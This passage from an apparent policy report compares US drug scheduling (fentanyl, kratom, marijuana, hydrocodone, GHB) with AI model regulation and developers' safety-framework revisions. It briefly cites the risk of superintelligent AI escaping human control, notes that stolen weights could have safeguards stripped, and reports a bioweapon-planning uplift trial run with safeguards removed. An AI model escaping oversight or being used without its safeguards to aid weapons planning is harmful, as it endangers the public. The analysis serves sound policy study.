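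That fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal, took over much of the market, and overdose deaths kept rising for several years. Other makers switched to nitazenes, strong opioids whose different structure puts them outside the fentanyl definition. Scheduling a structural class stops chemists from evading the law with small changes to a molecule, but it also gives them a reason to start from a different one.

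The main objection is that chemical resemblance does not reliably predict what a substance does. Naloxone, the standard antidote to an opioid overdose, differs from the powerful painkiller oxymorphone only in one small group of atoms. A member of the fentanyl class could likewise be inactive, or could block opioids and be useful as an antidote. The 2025 law still puts it in Schedule I, so a scientist studying its effects faces the usual Schedule I obstacles. A person caught with a harmless member also faces prosecution.

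Congress had dealt with this better in 2012, when it placed a class of synthetic cannabis-like drugs in Schedule I. A substance belongs to that class only if it has one of several listed structures and laboratory tests show that it activates the brain's main cannabis receptor. Testing takes more work than checking a formula but much less than the full evaluation, and it leaves out inactive compounds. The fentanyl definition has no such test. Adding one might have kept much of the class ban's speed while excluding substances that don't act like opioids.

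Kratom is a case where a class ban isn't necessary. The Congressional Research Service observes that with only four substances at issue, the DEA may be able to make the permanent findings for each. The DEA will probably have more trouble with MGM-16 than with the others, because people will have little chance to abuse it while it is in Schedule I.

### Two AI models withdrawn for nineteen days

The closest thing to an emergency order for AI came on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Yet an executive order that month had disclaimed any intention to require licenses. It had called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic restored the two models on July 1, according to an October 2026 article in Lawfare,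 a legal publication, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

Congress wrote export controls to govern which goods and technology foreigners may receive. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can restrict a technology for reasons of national security or foreign policy. Those grounds are much broader than an imminent hazard, and the department doesn't have to show a pattern of past harm. The act also exempts it from most of the usual rules on public notice, hearings and judicial review. The department can act at once, while the DEA has to publish its reasons and wait 30 days before it bans a new opioid.

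A company can appeal most individual export decisions, but the appeal goes to the official in charge of export controls at the same department. Courts can still hear claims that the government has violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. FedEx made the second kind of claim in a case about its liability for customers' shipments, and in 2022 the D.C. Circuit agreed to hear it but rejected it. Anthropic had its models back in 19 days, before an appeal or lawsuit was likely to be decided.

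There are good reasons to want a power to restrict AI models quickly. If a model turned out to be able to help people attack hospitals or power grids, a month's public notice would give attackers a month to use it. A model that runs on its developer's computers is also easier to withdraw and restore than a drug. Anthropic could switch its models back on, whereas CBD American Shaman can't recover the tablets it destroyed.

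The need for speed doesn't justify keeping the reasons secret afterwards. Anyone can read the DEA's analysis of MGM-16 and see how thin it is. Much less is public about the June withdrawal and what followed, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Some of the detail could help attackers, but the government could presumably have published the general type of danger and the standard it applied without describing how to exploit anything.

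Informal requests are even harder to contest. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model because the government asked it to. A company that agrees to a request has no order to appeal, and nobody has to make a finding. Lawfare concludes that the arrangement works as a licensing system in practice, whatever the executive order says. That seems fair if companies believe that refusing could lead to an export control.

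### A court order or a ban by trait

Two proposals in Congress would replace this discretion with more definite rules, in opposite ways. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws, and it wouldn't require outside evaluators of models to be licensed. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

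A judge could stop an official who acted on rumor or to punish a company. But "imminent" and "catastrophic" are each hard to prove, and proving both before a disaster may be nearly impossible. The DEA needs to show only a hazard, which can be as small as one new opioid in a few states. The government would also have to get most of its evidence from the developer it was suing. The June order targeted Anthropic four months before the leak, so the company has an interest in a high standard, though that doesn't make a court hearing a bad idea.

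Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed the approach of the fentanyl law in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The list of traits is a form of class control because the government could stop a system for having a trait without proving that the system itself was dangerous.

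The argument for Bernie Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence is also the argument for scheduling fentanyl-related substances as a class. If a superintelligent system could escape human control, a government that waited to evaluate it would be too late, so the law has to stop developers earlier. The bill also faces a similar objection. The magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that it would cover systems people already use. If so, it would treat useful and fairly harmless models like the one it was written to prevent.

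An AI trait is harder to check than a chemical structure. A laboratory can establish a molecule's formula with near certainty, and the doubt is about its effects. The ability to improve other AI systems is more closely tied to the danger because it describes what a system does, but people will disagree about whether a given model has it. Models already write much of their developers' code, so a legislator who wanted to ban self-improvement would have to specify how much of that work to prohibit and how to measure it. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. A ban on one trait would catch fewer systems by accident, but it would still have to define that trait.

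### Proof, expiry and review compared

| Measure | What the government must show | When control ends | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary scheduling | An imminent hazard to public safety | After two years, or three at most, unless a permanent rule or a new law replaces it | A criminal court, if a defendant raises it |
| Fentanyl law of 2025 | That a substance fits the structure | When Congress changes the law or the DEA moves a member out | Courts, on constitutional grounds |
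| Export control of June 2026 | A national security or foreign policy reason | When the Commerce Department lifts it | An official in the same department; courts on narrow grounds |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | An imminent catastrophic risk | Presumably when the court lifts its order | A court, before the government can block the model |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Presumably that a system is superintelligent or has a listed trait | Presumably when Congress changes the law | Presumably the courts, in enforcement cases or on constitutional grounds |

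Neither standard of proof for AI would work well in place of the other. Under the leaked bill's test, the DEA could never have banned MGM-16, and it probably could not have banned 7-OH either, because 21 reported deaths are serious but not catastrophic. Under the export rules, it could have banned the entire kratom plant in 2016 without announcing the plan, and the public objections that stopped the ban would have come too late. A middle standard would let the government act quickly on a serious and specific danger that it describes in writing, but require it to convince a judge within weeks to keep the ban in place. Companies can choose to be more cautious, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it applied stricter safeguards to a model before establishing that the model needed them.

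An expiry date is useful only if somebody has to justify an extension. To extend a temporary order into a third year, the DEA has to start ordinary proceedings, which forces it to begin collecting the evidence it skipped. Congress kept renewing the fentanyl order without requiring anything similar, and most members of the class were as untested in 2025 as in 2018. Two years would also be far too long for AI models. A company may replace a model within months, so a two-year ban would in effect be permanent, and the government would never have to defend it.

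## What a tier triggers, and dividing one substance between tiers

Many laws outside the Controlled Substances Act refer to its schedules, so moving a drug to another schedule can also change a company's tax bill or an employer's drug tests. That gives people a stake in a drug's schedule even if they have no particular view of the drug.

For marijuana sellers, the most expensive of these laws is a tax rule. In 1981 the US Tax Court let a Minneapolis man who sold amphetamines, cocaine and marijuana deduct his business expenses. Congress reacted the next year with Section 280E of the tax code, which denies most deductions to any business that illegally sells drugs in Schedule I or II. Congress was thinking of street dealers, but the rule also applied to the marijuana shops that states later licensed.

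Suppose a licensed shop sells $10 million of marijuana a year. It pays $6 million for the marijuana and $3 million for rent, wages and other costs, leaving a pre-tax profit of $1 million. Under Section 280E, it can subtract what it paid for the marijuana but not the other $3 million. It owes the 21% corporate tax on $4 million, or $840,000, and keeps $160,000. If marijuana moves to Schedule III, the shop owes tax only on its $1 million profit, or $210,000, and keeps $790,000. Its after-tax profit rises almost fivefold even though the marijuana, the customers and the risks are the same.

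### What changes between Schedule I and Schedule III

The table draws mainly on Congressional Research Service's *Legal Consequences of Rescheduling Marijuana* (2025).

| Matter | What the law refers to | Effect of a move to Schedule III |
|---|---|---|
| Business tax deductions | Schedules I and II | Businesses can claim them |
| Some criminal penalties | The drug's schedule | Lower |
| Production quotas | Schedules I and II | The CSA no longer requires them |
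| Research registration | The schedule, and marijuana by name | Easier in general, but the special rules for marijuana remain |
| Medical supply | The schedule, and FDA approval | Doctors could prescribe an approved marijuana medicine |
| Minimum sentences based on quantity | Marijuana by name | No change |
| Recreational sale and possession | Any controlled substance | Still a federal crime |
| Gun ownership by unlawful users | Any controlled substance | No change |
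| Interstate sale of unapproved medicines | FDA approval | Still unlawful |

Most of the last column follows from the middle one. A law that refers to a schedule by number starts or stops applying to a drug when the drug moves into or out of that schedule. A law that names marijuana isn't affected, which is why dealing in 1,000 kilograms still carries a minimum of ten years in prison. Laws that cover every controlled substance would stop applying to marijuana only if the government removed it from the schedules altogether. Banks that handle marijuana money still risk breaking money-laundering law as long as the underlying sale is a crime.

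So a patient who hears that marijuana has moved to Schedule III may overestimate the legal benefits. The change helps a shop's owner a great deal but does little for someone facing a long sentence for trafficking.

### Hydrocodone moves up a schedule

Marijuana is an example of what people hope to gain from a looser schedule, while the painkiller hydrocodone is one of the best-studied cases of a move to a stricter one. In 1970 Congress put products containing only hydrocodone in Schedule II, but put tablets that combined a limited dose with another medicine, usually acetaminophen, in the less strict Schedule III. The combination tablets became the most prescribed medicine in the country, and many people became addicted to them.

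| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1999 | A physician petitions the DEA to move the combinations to Schedule II |
| 2004 | The DEA asks HHS for an evaluation |
| 2008 | HHS recommends keeping them in Schedule III |
| 2009 | The DEA asks HHS to look again |
| 2012 | Congress orders the FDA to hold a public meeting of advisers |
| January 2013 | The advisers vote 19 to 10 for Schedule II |
| December 2013 | HHS recommends Schedule II |
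| February 2014 | The DEA proposes the move |
| October 6, 2014 | The move takes effect |

For patients, the main difference was in refills. Schedule III allows a doctor to phone in a prescription with up to five refills within six months. Schedule II allows no refills and generally requires a written or electronic prescription, though a doctor can issue several at once to cover 90 days. Under some states' laws, nurse practitioners and physician assistants could prescribe Schedule III drugs but not Schedule II drugs, so they lost the power to prescribe hydrocodone when the federal government rescheduled it.

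Federal health officials Christopher Jones, Peter Lurie and Douglas Throckmorton measured the national effect in a 2016 research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. In the twelve months after the change, pharmacies dispensed 26.3 million fewer prescriptions for hydrocodone combinations than in the twelve months before, a fall of 22%, and 1.1 billion fewer tablets, a fall of 16%. The end of refills accounted for roughly three-quarters of the fall in prescriptions.

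The number of tablets fell by a smaller percentage than the number of prescriptions, so the average prescription got bigger. The percentages imply a rise from about 58 tablets to about 62. Doctors apparently made up for some of the lost refills by prescribing more tablets at the start.

Joceline Habbouche and colleagues found the same behavior among surgery patients in *Association of Hydrocodone Schedule Change With Opioid Prescriptions Following Surgery* (2018). They used insurance claims for about 22,000 patients in Michigan to look for a break in the trend when the schedule changed. The first prescription after an operation grew by the equivalent of about seven hydrocodone tablets, while the total that patients received over 30 days didn't change significantly. The stricter schedule may have left these patients with more spare tablets at home, which is one of the ways people start misusing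 opioids.

The evidence on substitution is mixed. Jones and his colleagues found that prescriptions for other opioids rose by 4.9%, but the number of tablets rose by only 1.2%. Legal prescriptions for other opioids therefore replaced only a small part of the hydrocodone that patients no longer received.

Some buyers turned to illicit online markets. James Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids on buying through online illicit marketplaces*, tracked sales on 31 hidden websites. By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7% of drug sales by American sellers on these sites, compared with the 6.7% their model predicted without the new schedule. They found no similar rise in sales of sedatives or stimulants, or in sales of prescription opioids outside the United States. Buyers also shifted toward fentanyl, which is far more dangerous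 than hydrocodone.

The comparison with other drugs and countries makes this study more persuasive than a simple before-and-after count. But these websites were a small part of the illegal market, so a doubled share there is weak evidence of how many patients turned to illegal drugs. American doctors had also been prescribing fewer opioids since about 2012, so some of the national fall in prescriptions should be attributed to that trend. The fall after October 2014 was too sudden for the trend to explain all of it.

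None of the three studies measured whether fewer people became addicted or died. The stricter schedule clearly reduced the supply of the drug it covered, mostly by making refills less convenient. Whether it made the public safer depends on what people took instead.

### One substance in two schedules

Before 2014, hydrocodone was in two schedules at once, and several other drugs still are.

| Substance | Stricter placement | Milder placement | What separates them |
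|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocodone, until 2014 | Schedule II | Schedule III | A limited dose, mixed with another medicine |
| GHB | Schedule I | Schedule III | FDA approval |
| THC | Schedule I | Schedule II (Syndros, a liquid) and III (Marinol, a capsule) | The approved product |
| Marijuana, since April 2026 | Schedule I | Schedule III | FDA approval or a state medical license |

GHB is a sedative that some people take at parties and that rapists have used to drug their victims. It also helps people with narcolepsy, who fall asleep suddenly during the day. In 2000 Congress put GHB in Schedule I but provided that any GHB product the FDA approved would go in Schedule III. The FDA approved one, Xyrem, in 2002, and required the manufacturer to supply it through a single pharmacy that kept a register of patients and doctors.

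Congress also applied the heavier penalties for Schedule I GHB to anyone who illegally sells Xyrem, even though the medicine is in Schedule III. The milder schedule therefore covers the medicine only while it stays in the distribution channel that makes it safer.

The government divides THC among three schedules. Marinol, a capsule, is in Schedule III, while Syndros, a liquid with the same active molecule, is in Schedule II. THC outside an approved product is generally in Schedule I.

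These arrangements let patients have a useful medicine without loosening control of the street drug. They can also protect a company from competition, because another maker's version of the same molecule stays in Schedule I until it is approved. They work only if an inspector can tell the versions apart. That is fairly easy with Xyrem, because one pharmacy ships labeled bottles to named patients. Marijuana is harder to sort, since a jar sold to a patient and a jar sold to a tourist may come from the same plant.

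### The order of April 2026

The marijuana order that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche signed on April 22, 2026 created the largest split so far. Everything outside FDA-approved medicines and state medical licenses stayed in Schedule I, including recreational marijuana and bulk material without a state license. The order didn't move Marinol or Syndros. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the part on approved medicines seems to be for products the FDA may approve later, so for now the order affects nearly only state-licensed marijuana in practice.

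Blanche avoided the usual hearing by relying on the CSA's treaty provision and the Single Convention of 1961. His argument, set out in the order attached to New Directions Addiction Recovery Services' *Petition for Review of Final Agency Action* (2026), runs roughly as follows:

1. The treaty requires the United States to control cannabis, so the shorter route is open.
2. A 2024 opinion by the Justice Department's lawyers found that Schedule III would meet most of the treaty's demands.
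3. Several schedules would therefore be lawful, and the Attorney General can choose the one closest to what HHS recommended in 2023.
4. New regulations can fill the gaps that Schedule III leaves.
5. The treaty allows cannabis only for medical and scientific purposes, so the order stops at medical marijuana.

The gaps in step 4 required some odd arrangements. Schedule III drugs usually need no import permit and have no production quota, so the order adds both for marijuana. The treaty also requires governments to buy the whole cannabis crop, so the DEA will buy each registered grower's harvest at a nominal price and sell it straight back for the same amount plus a fee. Until the DEA sells it back, the grower must keep the crop in a building the DEA can enter.

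The federal government otherwise relied on the states' safeguards. A shop that registers with the DEA can follow state rules on security, labeling and disposal. A patient needs only a state certificate with a name, an address, a date and a practitioner's signature. A normal prescription also specifies the drug, strength, quantity and directions. If a state suspends a shop's license, its DEA registration stops automatically.

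That last rule is sensible for a split schedule, because the milder treatment ends when the basis for it ends. But forty states each have their own rules, and opponents object in their petition that these differ too much in potency limits, qualifying illnesses and oversight to form one category. A federal official can't tell how safe Schedule III marijuana is without knowing which state it came from.

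The split also creates trouble for shops that sell to both patients and recreational customers, some of them under a single state license. Regulatory Oversight's *Partial marijuana rescheduling* (2026) advises such businesses to think carefully before they register, because registration brings federal scrutiny and their recreational sales are still a federal crime. The two kinds of sales are also taxed differently. If the shop in the earlier example made half its sales to patients, and the tax authorities let it divide its accounts evenly, it would owe $105,000 on the medical half and $420,000 on the recreational half.

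### Lawsuits from both directions

Opponents filed three petitions against the order in May, and the D.C. Circuit combined them. The challengers include the campaign group Smart Approaches to Marijuana, a drug-testing trade association, Nebraska and Indiana, several physicians, and MMJ, a company developing cannabis medicines through the FDA's normal process (Malyshev and Ganley, 2026, *D.C. Circuit challenge and DEA hearing*).

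The challengers' main argument comes from the D.C. Circuit's own 1977 ruling in the NORML case, in which the court read the treaty provision narrowly. They infer that the Attorney General can't use the provision to put marijuana below Schedule II unless the treaty requires it, and the treaty plainly doesn't require Schedule III.

Blanche argued in a footnote to the order that the judges in the 1977 ruling had relied on the law's legislative history instead of its plain text, which tells the Attorney General to act "without regard to" the usual procedures. He added that HHS had in any case already evaluated marijuana in 2023, so the DEA had met any requirement to consult it.

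The second answer is stronger. In 1977 the court was mainly protecting HHS's role, and by 2026 HHS had written a full evaluation and recommended the schedule Blanche chose. The first answer would require the D.C. Circuit to disregard its own precedent, which an ordinary three-judge panel can't do. Under either answer, the opponents still don't get the hearing they would have had under the normal procedure. If several schedules satisfy the treaty, as Blanche says, it's hard to see how the treaty required him to move marijuana out of its existing schedule.

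The challengers also call the result a "hybrid" schedule that Congress never enacted, since it applies quotas and permits from the top two schedules to a Schedule III drug. They add that a state license can't justify the government treating chemically identical products differently. This second argument seems weak as a general objection. GHB and THC have been divided between schedules for decades, and a safeguard can be a good reason to treat two identical products differently. But Congress itself divided GHB, and each of the THC medicines had passed FDA review.

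The Justice Department replied that some of the challengers were really defending their income. Cannabis Business Times' *Cannabis Prohibition Interests Don't Systemically Align With American Public, DOJ Says* quotes the department's description of "pocketbook interests served by keeping all marijuana in Schedule I". Drug-testing firms stand to lose business, and MMJ would face competitors who skipped the FDA process it has spent millions on. The testers' worry makes sense because other rules refer to the schedules, including President Reagan's 1986 order on drug-free federal workplaces, which defines illegal drugs as those in Schedules I and II. But the challengers' financial interests don't make their reading of the treaty provision wrong.

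In September the court refused to suspend the order while the case continues because the challengers had not met the "stringent requirements" for a stay (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*). The judges didn't rule on whether the order is legal or whether the challengers have standing (Becker's Behavioral Health, *DC Circuit keeps marijuana Schedule III order intact amid legal challenge*). In a brief filed on November 24, the challengers called the order "audacious agency overreach" (Angell, 2026, *Marijuana Opponents Say Trump's 'Audacious' Rescheduling Move Is Illegal*).

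Marijuana companies are also suing over the conditions for getting the benefits of Schedule III. In October the DEA announced that it had registered hundreds of medical marijuana businesses and issued new guidance. Three companies then sued over the restrictions (Angell, 2026, *Medical Marijuana Companies Sue DEA In Federal Court Over Restrictions*), and others followed. Three Republican-led states sided with the companies, arguing that the restrictions would harm state programs and patients (Angell, 2026, *GOP-Led States Take Marijuana Businesses' Side In Legal Challenge*).

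By November 25, the D.C. Circuit had temporarily blocked the DEA from enforcing the restrictions (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules*). The pause lifted a November 29 deadline for businesses that had applied on time, but it didn't stop cases in which the DEA had already ordered an applicant to show why it should be registered, according to Gilmore (2026), in *Court Pauses DEA's November 29 Deadline. What California Operators Need to Know*.

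In one autumn, the same court had cases from people who wanted marijuana back in Schedule I and from people who wanted easier terms in Schedule III. If the first group wins, the registrations and the tax relief could both disappear. That would be a heavy loss for businesses that have hired staff or borrowed money because of the new schedule.

### One AI model with different safeguards

AI developers have begun to divide their models similarly, offering the public one version and vetted users a less restricted one.

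OpenAI started a program called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Security workers can verify their identity, and companies can apply for whole teams. The model then refuses fewer of their requests, though OpenAI still forbids stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission. In April, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive for vetted defenders. It can help them look for flaws in finished software when they don't have the source code.

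Anthropic opened a Cyber Verification Program the same month, alongside its Claude Opus 4.7 model. Security professionals can apply for permission to do work that the model's safeguards would otherwise block. Anthropic at first limited a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners, mostly large technology companies, for defensive security work.

OpenAI's August 2025 safety document for GPT-5 describes a special access program for biology. Applicants need a beneficial project and good biosafety and security controls. OpenAI stops blocking answers that could serve either research or harm for applicants it approves, but still blocks the most dangerous material on weapons.

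These programs resemble the supply of Xyrem more than the marijuana order, because the company that makes the product also checks the users and can cut off any of them. A developer can also monitor what a vetted user asks, while a pharmacy can't monitor how a patient uses a drug at home. But some programs rely on the customer's own controls. If OpenAI approves a laboratory because of its biosafety rules and the laboratory stops following them, the reason for the milder treatment no longer holds, and OpenAI may not find out for months. The DEA at least has a rule that ends a shop's registration when its state license ends.

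A risk tier could rate either the model by itself or the model together with its safeguards. Under the second option, the public and vetted versions could be in different tiers. OpenAI tried a form of both in its first framework, from December 2023, which gave each model one score before safeguards and another after them.

Suppose a model can automate attacks on well-defended companies. The public version stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests. The version for vetted users stops only half, but it has a few thousand known users. Someone rating the model with its safeguards might put the public version in a low tier. That tier would suit the public version, but it would be a bad guide to how well the company should guard the weights, because a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards and would face no refusals.

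The tier should therefore apply to the model, and permission to release it should apply to a particular version with particular safeguards and users. OpenAI's current framework roughly does this, with one report on what the model can do and another on whether the safeguards are sufficient for a release. Drug law treats GHB similarly, keeping the substance in Schedule I while regulating one controlled product less strictly.

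A tier that ignores safeguards gives careful and careless developers the same label, which is a reasonable objection to it. A careful developer can still earn permission for wider release, which is the reward that matters commercially. It should have to earn that permission separately for each version, because evidence that the public version of a model is safe reveals little about the version for vetted users. Similarly, the FDA's review of Marinol reveals little about marijuana from a dispensary.

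Splitting access also doesn't stop people from switching to substitutes. After the 2014 hydrocodone decision, some people who couldn't get the drug bought fentanyl online. A security researcher or criminal whom a company turns away can instead use a model with downloadable weights and remove its safeguards. A developer that counts only the requests it blocks would miss this switching, as would anyone who judged the hydrocodone decision by hydrocodone prescriptions alone.

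### When other laws borrow the label

So far, a High or Critical rating mainly determines what the developer itself must do, so the developer loses relatively little by giving one. That could change if, for example, a legislature barred public agencies from buying any model rated High in cybersecurity, an insurer doubled its premiums for companies that used one, and the government required a license to export it. These rules wouldn't change how the developer measures the model, but a rating that once required some extra security work might now cost the company billions of dollars in sales. The same executives would still decide whether the test results were good enough to avoid that rating.

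The agency that schedules a drug doesn't pay the tax that depends on the schedule, but an AI company would bear the consequences of the rating it gives itself. Each new law that refers to a rating would therefore give the company another reason to keep it low. Rivals and customers would also have more reason to dispute ratings, as the drug testers now dispute marijuana's schedule.

Legislators can avoid some of this by naming the fact they care about in the rule itself. A purchasing rule could require that outside experts have tested the version an agency is buying, and an export rule could apply to transfers of weights. Congress wrote Section 280E to stop drug dealers from deducting their expenses, but tied it to a list that officials had drawn up for another purpose. As a result, forty-four years later, a shop's tax bill depends on how judges read a treaty provision unrelated to tax.

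## How AI developers have revised their own thresholds

An AI developer that wants to avoid a burdensome rating can interpret its test results generously or change what the rating means. Developers have used both powers, which drug law mostly separates. The DEA could move hydrocodone tablets from Schedule III to Schedule II, but only Congress can change the findings that Schedule II requires. The DEA has, however, had a lot of freedom to interpret those findings.

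In May 2025 Anthropic put a new model, Claude Opus 4, under stricter safeguards than any earlier Claude model. The threshold for those safeguards had not changed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a threshold for automated research without moving a model to a different tier. Two weeks earlier, it had reported that it was getting harder to show that its models were below that threshold.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

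The table uses the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and, for version 3.0, the comparison by GovAI.

| Version | Date | Added or tightened | Dropped, loosened or narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | The original levels and safeguards | |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | A threshold for speeding up AI research; a written case that each model is far enough from the thresholds | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided leads only to more tests; full testing every six months instead of three |
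| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | A threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programs | The promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | A sabotage threshold; Risk Reports; a public list of safety goals | The implied promise to pause; the lower research threshold; radiological and nuclear weapons |
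| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | | The research threshold means doubled progress, not doubled productivity |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | | The threshold for new weapons covers only models that replace scarce experts |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report | Steady progress doesn't cross the research threshold, even if AI is sustaining it; fewer staff are sure to see unredacted reports |

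Under the current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences. Unlike the DEA when it makes an ordinary rule, Anthropic doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments.

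Anthropic has given reasons for most of the looser terms. In 2024 it said it had included the self-copying threshold to have some limit in place while it learned more about the threats, but by then it thought the abilities it had described didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards. It also admitted finishing its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months because it thought the short deadline led to rushed tests. That reason is plausible, but a company that found the deadline inconvenient would give the same one.

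The largest change was Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that language nine months later, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

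GovAI reports another reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because crossing one would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The two GovAI researchers disliked the new version at first, and still worried that it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. On balance, they preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it probably wouldn't keep.

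Anthropic didn't explain why it had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also finds it odd that the policy doesn't include cyberattacks among the main threats. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview mainly because of the model's hacking ability, although no threshold in the policy required that.

### What OpenAI dropped and Google added

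OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks less often.

| Framework | Date | Added or tightened | Dropped or loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first version | December 2023 | Ratings from Low to Critical for cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy | |
| OpenAI, version 2 | April 15, 2025 | A separate area for AI self-improvement; five conditions for including an area | Persuasion; the Low and Medium ratings; ratings for autonomy and for nuclear and radiological weapons |
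| Google DeepMind, version 1 | May 2024 | Critical levels for autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and AI research | |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 | February 2025 | Recommended security for each level; an approach to deceptive models | The separate level for autonomy |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | September 2025 | A level for harmful manipulation; reviews of large-scale internal use for advanced research models | |

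Both companies approve changes internally. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and the leadership decides.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the second version as focusing more sharply on the risks that matter most and setting stronger requirements for reducing them. Press coverage concentrated on what was missing, with Goldman and Kahn (2025) reporting in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI reasoned that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and planned to address it through its usage rules instead.

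In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz rejected that reason. The framework's first version defined a Critical model as one that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He accepted that society has to deal with some of the effects of persuasive AI, but didn't think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

OpenAI published the new version of its safety framework, which dropped the persuasion category, one day before it released its o3 model. Despite the suspicious timing, the category probably wasn't about to block a release, because OpenAI's earlier models had scored only Medium for persuasion. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a level for manipulation to its own framework. The two companies had seen much the same published research, so they probably disagreed about which harms belong in a safety framework, not about what the models could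 do.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the company's list of changes didn't mention that it had reduced its commitment to testing fine-tuned models. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and worried that a model could greatly help human attackers before it automated anything. The critic also thought the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. Less than seventeen months later, OpenAI decided that a model had reached it.

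### When a rival releases a riskier model

All three developers have reserved some freedom to respond to what their competitors do. Anthropic's 2023 clause allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could do so if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

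Since version 3.0, Anthropic has made weaker baseline promises and added stronger ones that depend on its rivals. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary. It will also make a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

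Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework makes some of the company's protections depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

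These clauses are reasonable up to a point. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a weapon, blocking the same explanation in another model prevents less harm than it otherwise would. But each company judges its rivals' safeguards for itself, usually without seeing their internal tests, and profits from concluding that they are worse than its own. Drug law has no equivalent, so the DEA can't put one opioid in a looser schedule on the grounds that dealers are already selling a stronger one.

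### Two standards of proof

A developer can wait for evidence that a model has a dangerous ability before tightening safeguards. A stricter standard requires the developer to tighten them unless it has evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Under the Controlled Substances Act, weak evidence that people abuse a drug favors looser control, while weak evidence of an accepted medical use keeps a controlled drug in Schedule I.

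The choice of standard matters most when the tests are poor. Developers call a test saturated when models get nearly everything right. A saturated test can't rule out a dangerous ability, and it can't prove one either if the questions were easier than the real task. With such a result, developers would tighten safeguards under a standard that requires them to rule the ability out, but not under one that requires proof of it.

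Google DeepMind's early-warning alerts fall between the two standards. In August 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the company had not established that the model had reached the critical level.

### Claude Opus 4 and the trial of May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that its new model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons, though it hadn't determined that the model had done so. It had ruled this out for every earlier model.

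Some of the evidence came from an uplift trial, which Anthropic described in the model's system card. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

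| Help available | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% (±13) | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% (±11) | 1.7 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% (±13) | 2.5 times |

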